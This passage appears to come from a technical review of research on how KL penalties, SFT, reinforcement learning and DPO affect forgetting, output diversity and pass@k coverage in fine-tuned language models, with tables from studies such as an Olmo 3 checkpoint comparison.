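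If these runs used GRPO's standard k3 term, the penalty had the gradient of forward KL at each token, so the runs provide little evidence about a reverse-KL penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests underestimated forgetting in reinforcement learning because they used old or narrow tasks. They trained models in sequence on five recent image tasks that were less familiar to them. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, caused less forgetting than SFT, but the loss was still substantial. Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

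On the five training tasks, they compared GRPO with and without a penalty. The table shows average accuracy immediately after training on each task and again at the end:

| Model and training | After each task | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 2B, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
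| 2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |

Final accuracy was higher with the penalty in the 4B model but lower in the 2B model, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't reliably improve retention. Accuracy dropped less with the penalty in both models, but the 2B model also learned much less with it, so it had less to forget.

They point out that the usual penalty compares the two policies only on prompts from the current task. A model can stay close to its reference on mathematics while changing a lot on medical images. They prove a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead:

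loss of average reward ≤ B √(KL/2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, and KL is the forward KL from the old policy to the new one, computed over whole responses to prompts from the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and this KL is 0.02, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for either order of the arguments, so reverse KL on the same prompts gives a bound of the same form. Using prompts from the old task matters more than the direction of the KL.

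Luo and colleagues' own method needs no old prompts. It discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. The 4B model finished at 67.3% with this method, compared with 55.9% with the best of the other reinforcement learning methods.

Adding a KL penalty to SFT has given mixed results. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse-KL penalty while training Qwen3-8B on financial or science questions. A weak penalty hardly reduced forgetting, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring old skills. By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a KL penalty with β = 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but somewhat reduced learning. When replay was combined with a penalty of β = 0.001, forgetting fell more than sevenfold and the model learned as well as with standard fine-tuning.

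A penalty can also hold back learning by preserving wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits forward KL into three parts, which measure changes in how often the policy is right, in the proportions among correct answers and in the proportions among wrong ones. Suppose a policy goes from 40% algebraic, 10% geometric and 50% wrong proofs to 76%, 19% and 5%. The forward KL is 0.83, all of it because the policy is right more often. The paper's method, CoKL, penalises only changes in the proportions among correct answers, so its penalty here would be zero. CoKL can also apply that penalty on a separate set of prompts, such as those from an earlier task.

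### Separating direction from data

SFT on outside demonstrations trains the model to imitate them, including their style, while reinforcement learning reinforces any answer that earns the reward. The theorems of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan don't explain why reinforcement learning without a penalty kept old skills, because those runs had no target mixture that included the old behaviour.

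Distillation allows a cleaner test. A student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, so the teacher is the target whichever direction of KL the student minimises. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied the KL direction, the learning rate and whether the text came from the teacher or the current student. They computed each KL over the full vocabulary, which avoids estimators with the wrong gradient.

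In their main experiments, Piskorz and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers to train 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, then measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks. At a learning rate of 10^-5, average performance changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10^-5, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. These ranges cover both KL directions and both sources of training text (the teacher's and the student's own), so the learning rate mattered much more than either choice. In a wider test on Countdown, students that learned from the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those that learned from their own.

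This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that fresh data by itself prevents forgetting. It doesn't overturn the comparisons with reinforcement learning, because a teacher that supplies probabilities for every token gives much more information than a right-or-wrong reward. *RL's Razor* also compared the methods across a range of learning rates, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain its result. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT but also reduced accuracy on the new task, whereas Piskorz and colleagues found that forward-KL distillation at the lower rate preserved both old skills and accuracy on the new task. The teacher's full probabilities may explain the difference, since they don't force the student to copy one answer.

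KL direction had a larger effect on learning. Students trained with forward KL averaged 71–73% accuracy under every combination of text source and learning rate, while those trained with reverse KL averaged anywhere from 35% to 72%. Forward KL also produced larger gains in pass@k. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning recent news also did better with forward KL, reaching 38% accuracy compared with 11% for reverse KL, with all other settings the same. A model may keep its old skills simply because it has barely learned the new task, so a fair test of KL direction has to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task.

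## Evidence from released models

The experiments so far used models that researchers trained for the comparison. Some developers also release a checkpoint after each stage of training, so we can measure where variety falls in models that people use. But released models differ in data, prompt format and length of training, and almost all of them were trained with either a penalty written as reverse KL or no penalty. So they can show that variety falls after fine-tuning, but not that the direction of the KL caused it.

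### SFT compared with RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* was the first careful comparison of output variety after SFT and after RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with a reverse-KL penalty of β = 0.05. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, in meaning and in logic (how often they contradicted each other). GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries, but they varied much less than the SFT summaries in wording and meaning, and hardly differed from them in logical variety.

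Kirk and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the two models when they compared summaries of different posts. They also tested AlpacaFarm, a set of released instruction-following models, and saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect their measures don't work well on long answers.

They then varied β from 0.01 to 1.0 on the summarisation task, expecting a stronger penalty to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Instead, stronger penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. The target policy approaches the SFT model as β grows, so training must not have reached that target. One possible cause is noise. The penalty was part of each response's reward, so raising β also magnified the penalty's random variation.

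*SuperHF* (2023) replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training and reports the opposite result. Its LLaMA model trained without a KL penalty earned the highest rewards but produced completions that were very similar to one another. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the completions were about as varied as the original model's and the reward was slightly lower. So a KL penalty can protect variety in practice, as the theory predicts, but whether it does depends on the training method.

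### Where variety falls in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the checkpoints and the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, with 16 answers to each prompt. Three lines of models start from the same base model:

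- Think models learn to reason at length before answering. Their SFT data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used data from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models skip SFT and go straight to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers varied in meaning by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distances between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed this average, in percentage points of the base model's value.

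| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety in both full model lines came from SFT, even though SFT minimises a forward KL. If the training data is narrow, a model that covers all of it is still narrow. The reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty, slightly raised variety in one line and lowered it in the other.

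DPO is the only stage here with a reverse-KL objective, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as mode-seeking by construction. But DPO removed 23 points in one line and 4 in the other, so the direction of the KL can't explain the size of the loss by itself. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Think model had little variety left to lose before DPO. The two lines also used different preference data, and neither includes a forward-KL version of DPO for comparison.

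RL-Zero appears to keep much more variety than the other two lines, but it also learned less, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones will seem more varied than a model that gives sixteen right ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, and calculated how much of the drop remained:

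| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The result also depends on whether we measure variety of wording or variety of meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

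*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* makes a related distinction between variety in a model's next-token predictions and variety in its finished outputs. It finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared how more than 70 models answered open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 prompts and measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

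For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers from the whole collection have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because answers to different prompts don't share a topic. They measured pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the first baseline suggested.

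They also examined the study's best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the original answers, 90% used a river and 3% used anything to do with weaving. In answers from 15 newer models, 81% used a river. These answers are very concentrated, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study compared the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

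Comparing a model's outputs with human ones could change the conclusion about whether the model has collapsed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as collapsed only if its outputs are less varied than those of the distribution it should match. It finds that outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

Requests for a random choice avoid this problem because we know the right distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose uniformly among options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the top option led by more than 14 nats, making it over a million times as likely as its rival. Doubling the sampling temperature would halve a 14-nat gap to 7, still a ratio of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces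 the failure to instruction training. This is the clearest case of lost frequencies in released models, and it resembles the 1-or-2 experiment, in which training collapsed under a KL penalty in either direction.

### Base models and RLVR models at many attempts

For problems with a right answer, we can test whether a trained model still solves everything its base model could. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR versions, many of them released by other groups, on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RLVR models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts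 per problem.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19 at least once, all of which the base model had also solved. Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of them.

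They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and followed it over time. The test set has 821 problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

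Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while coverage hardly fell. The last 150 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7 points. These runs had no KL penalty, so neither forward nor reverse KL can have caused the drop.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed single-attempt accuracy but greatly reduced pass@128. The target policy keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so the drop is hard to explain from the target alone. Such a weak penalty has little influence on training, so the difference may be partly chance. If the run used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty also had the gradient of forward KL.

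Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, probably because R1 could solve problems that the base model couldn't.

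### Can RLVR extend what a model can solve?

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short and too narrow. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes this argument to ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer on a wider range of tasks. According to another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. More steps alone can't explain these gains, since in the table above more steps reduced coverage.

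*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives stronger evidence from a controlled setting. On the hardest test problems, the pretrained model produced almost no complete solutions in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved them reliably within 16 attempts. Training on the model's own correct answers raised performance faster at first, but the gains levelled off.

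*KARL* (2026), which trained the model GLM 4.5 Air to search for information, also argues that reinforcement learning taught new abilities. After three rounds, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of sixteen. But this could happen without any new ability. If training raised the success rate on every question from 10% to 60%, the trained model would succeed within two attempts 84% of the time, and the base model within sixteen attempts 81% of the time. Yue and colleagues' base models also usually needed far more than sixteen attempts to overtake the trained ones. The better evidence in *KARL* is that solutions appeared for previously unsolved prompts.

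Claims of lost coverage need the same care. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that such training doesn't expand what a model can do. The drop in pass@64 would match a model solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a crossover requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at a small number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one, on the same prompts. It also warns that a tight limit on answer length can create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to write longer, less disciplined solutions and so have more of them cut off.

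*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that both sides can be right because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. In its experiments on synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning helped only checkpoints that sometimes reached a full solution. Knowing the separate skills wasn't enough. After supervised training in combining the skills, the model began to find full solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

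### Causes other than KL direction

**People prefer familiar text.** Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in their 2025 paper on Verbalized Sampling. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators tend to favour responses to which the base model assigns higher probability, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will learn the same bias.

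We can work out what this does to the target policy. Suppose the bias adds α log π_ref(y) to each response's reward. With a reverse-KL penalty, the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

If α and β are both 0.1, the reference probabilities are squared, so two equally good responses with probabilities of 80% and 20% move to 94% and 6%. With a forward-KL penalty of the same strength, they move to 91% and 9%. Switching to forward KL would hardly help, because the bias is in the reward.

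The same paper's remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and then drawing one at random from the list. If a model can list several good jokes, fine-tuning has kept those answers and changed only how often the model gives them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt has a similar but limited effect. Their strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Neither result shows that annotators caused the loss.

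**The SFT data is narrow.** The main evidence is the Olmo 3 comparison. SFT on two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's variety, and further SFT on broader data then recovered a median of 40% of the loss. But the two datasets also differ in whether they include long reasoning, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the number of teachers while holding the rest fixed. They did rule out the alternative that variety is low because the Think models reason before answering. When they made these models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on mathematics and coding fell sharply but variety didn't recover.

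**Chat templates can reduce variety.** A chat template is the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as finding that templates reduce variety in the answers. This complicates comparisons between base models and the models fine-tuned from them. For example, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four training stages of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, but gives the base model plain prompts and the later stages their chat templates. A drop in variety between the base model and the SFT stage could come from the change in weights, the template or both.

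**Reward models separate answers that people rate equally.** Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores agreed with the human ratings much less well when answers were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed. Even a slight gap between two scores has a large effect on the policy when β is small.

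The comparison overstates the problem somewhat. Among answers of nearly equal quality, most of the remaining differences in the human averages are noise, so even a good reward model would agree with them less. Low agreement also doesn't show that the reward models favor the same style, which would be needed to explain why different companies' models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues don't settle why the answers are similar, but suggest that the models may have shared training data or been trained on one another's output.
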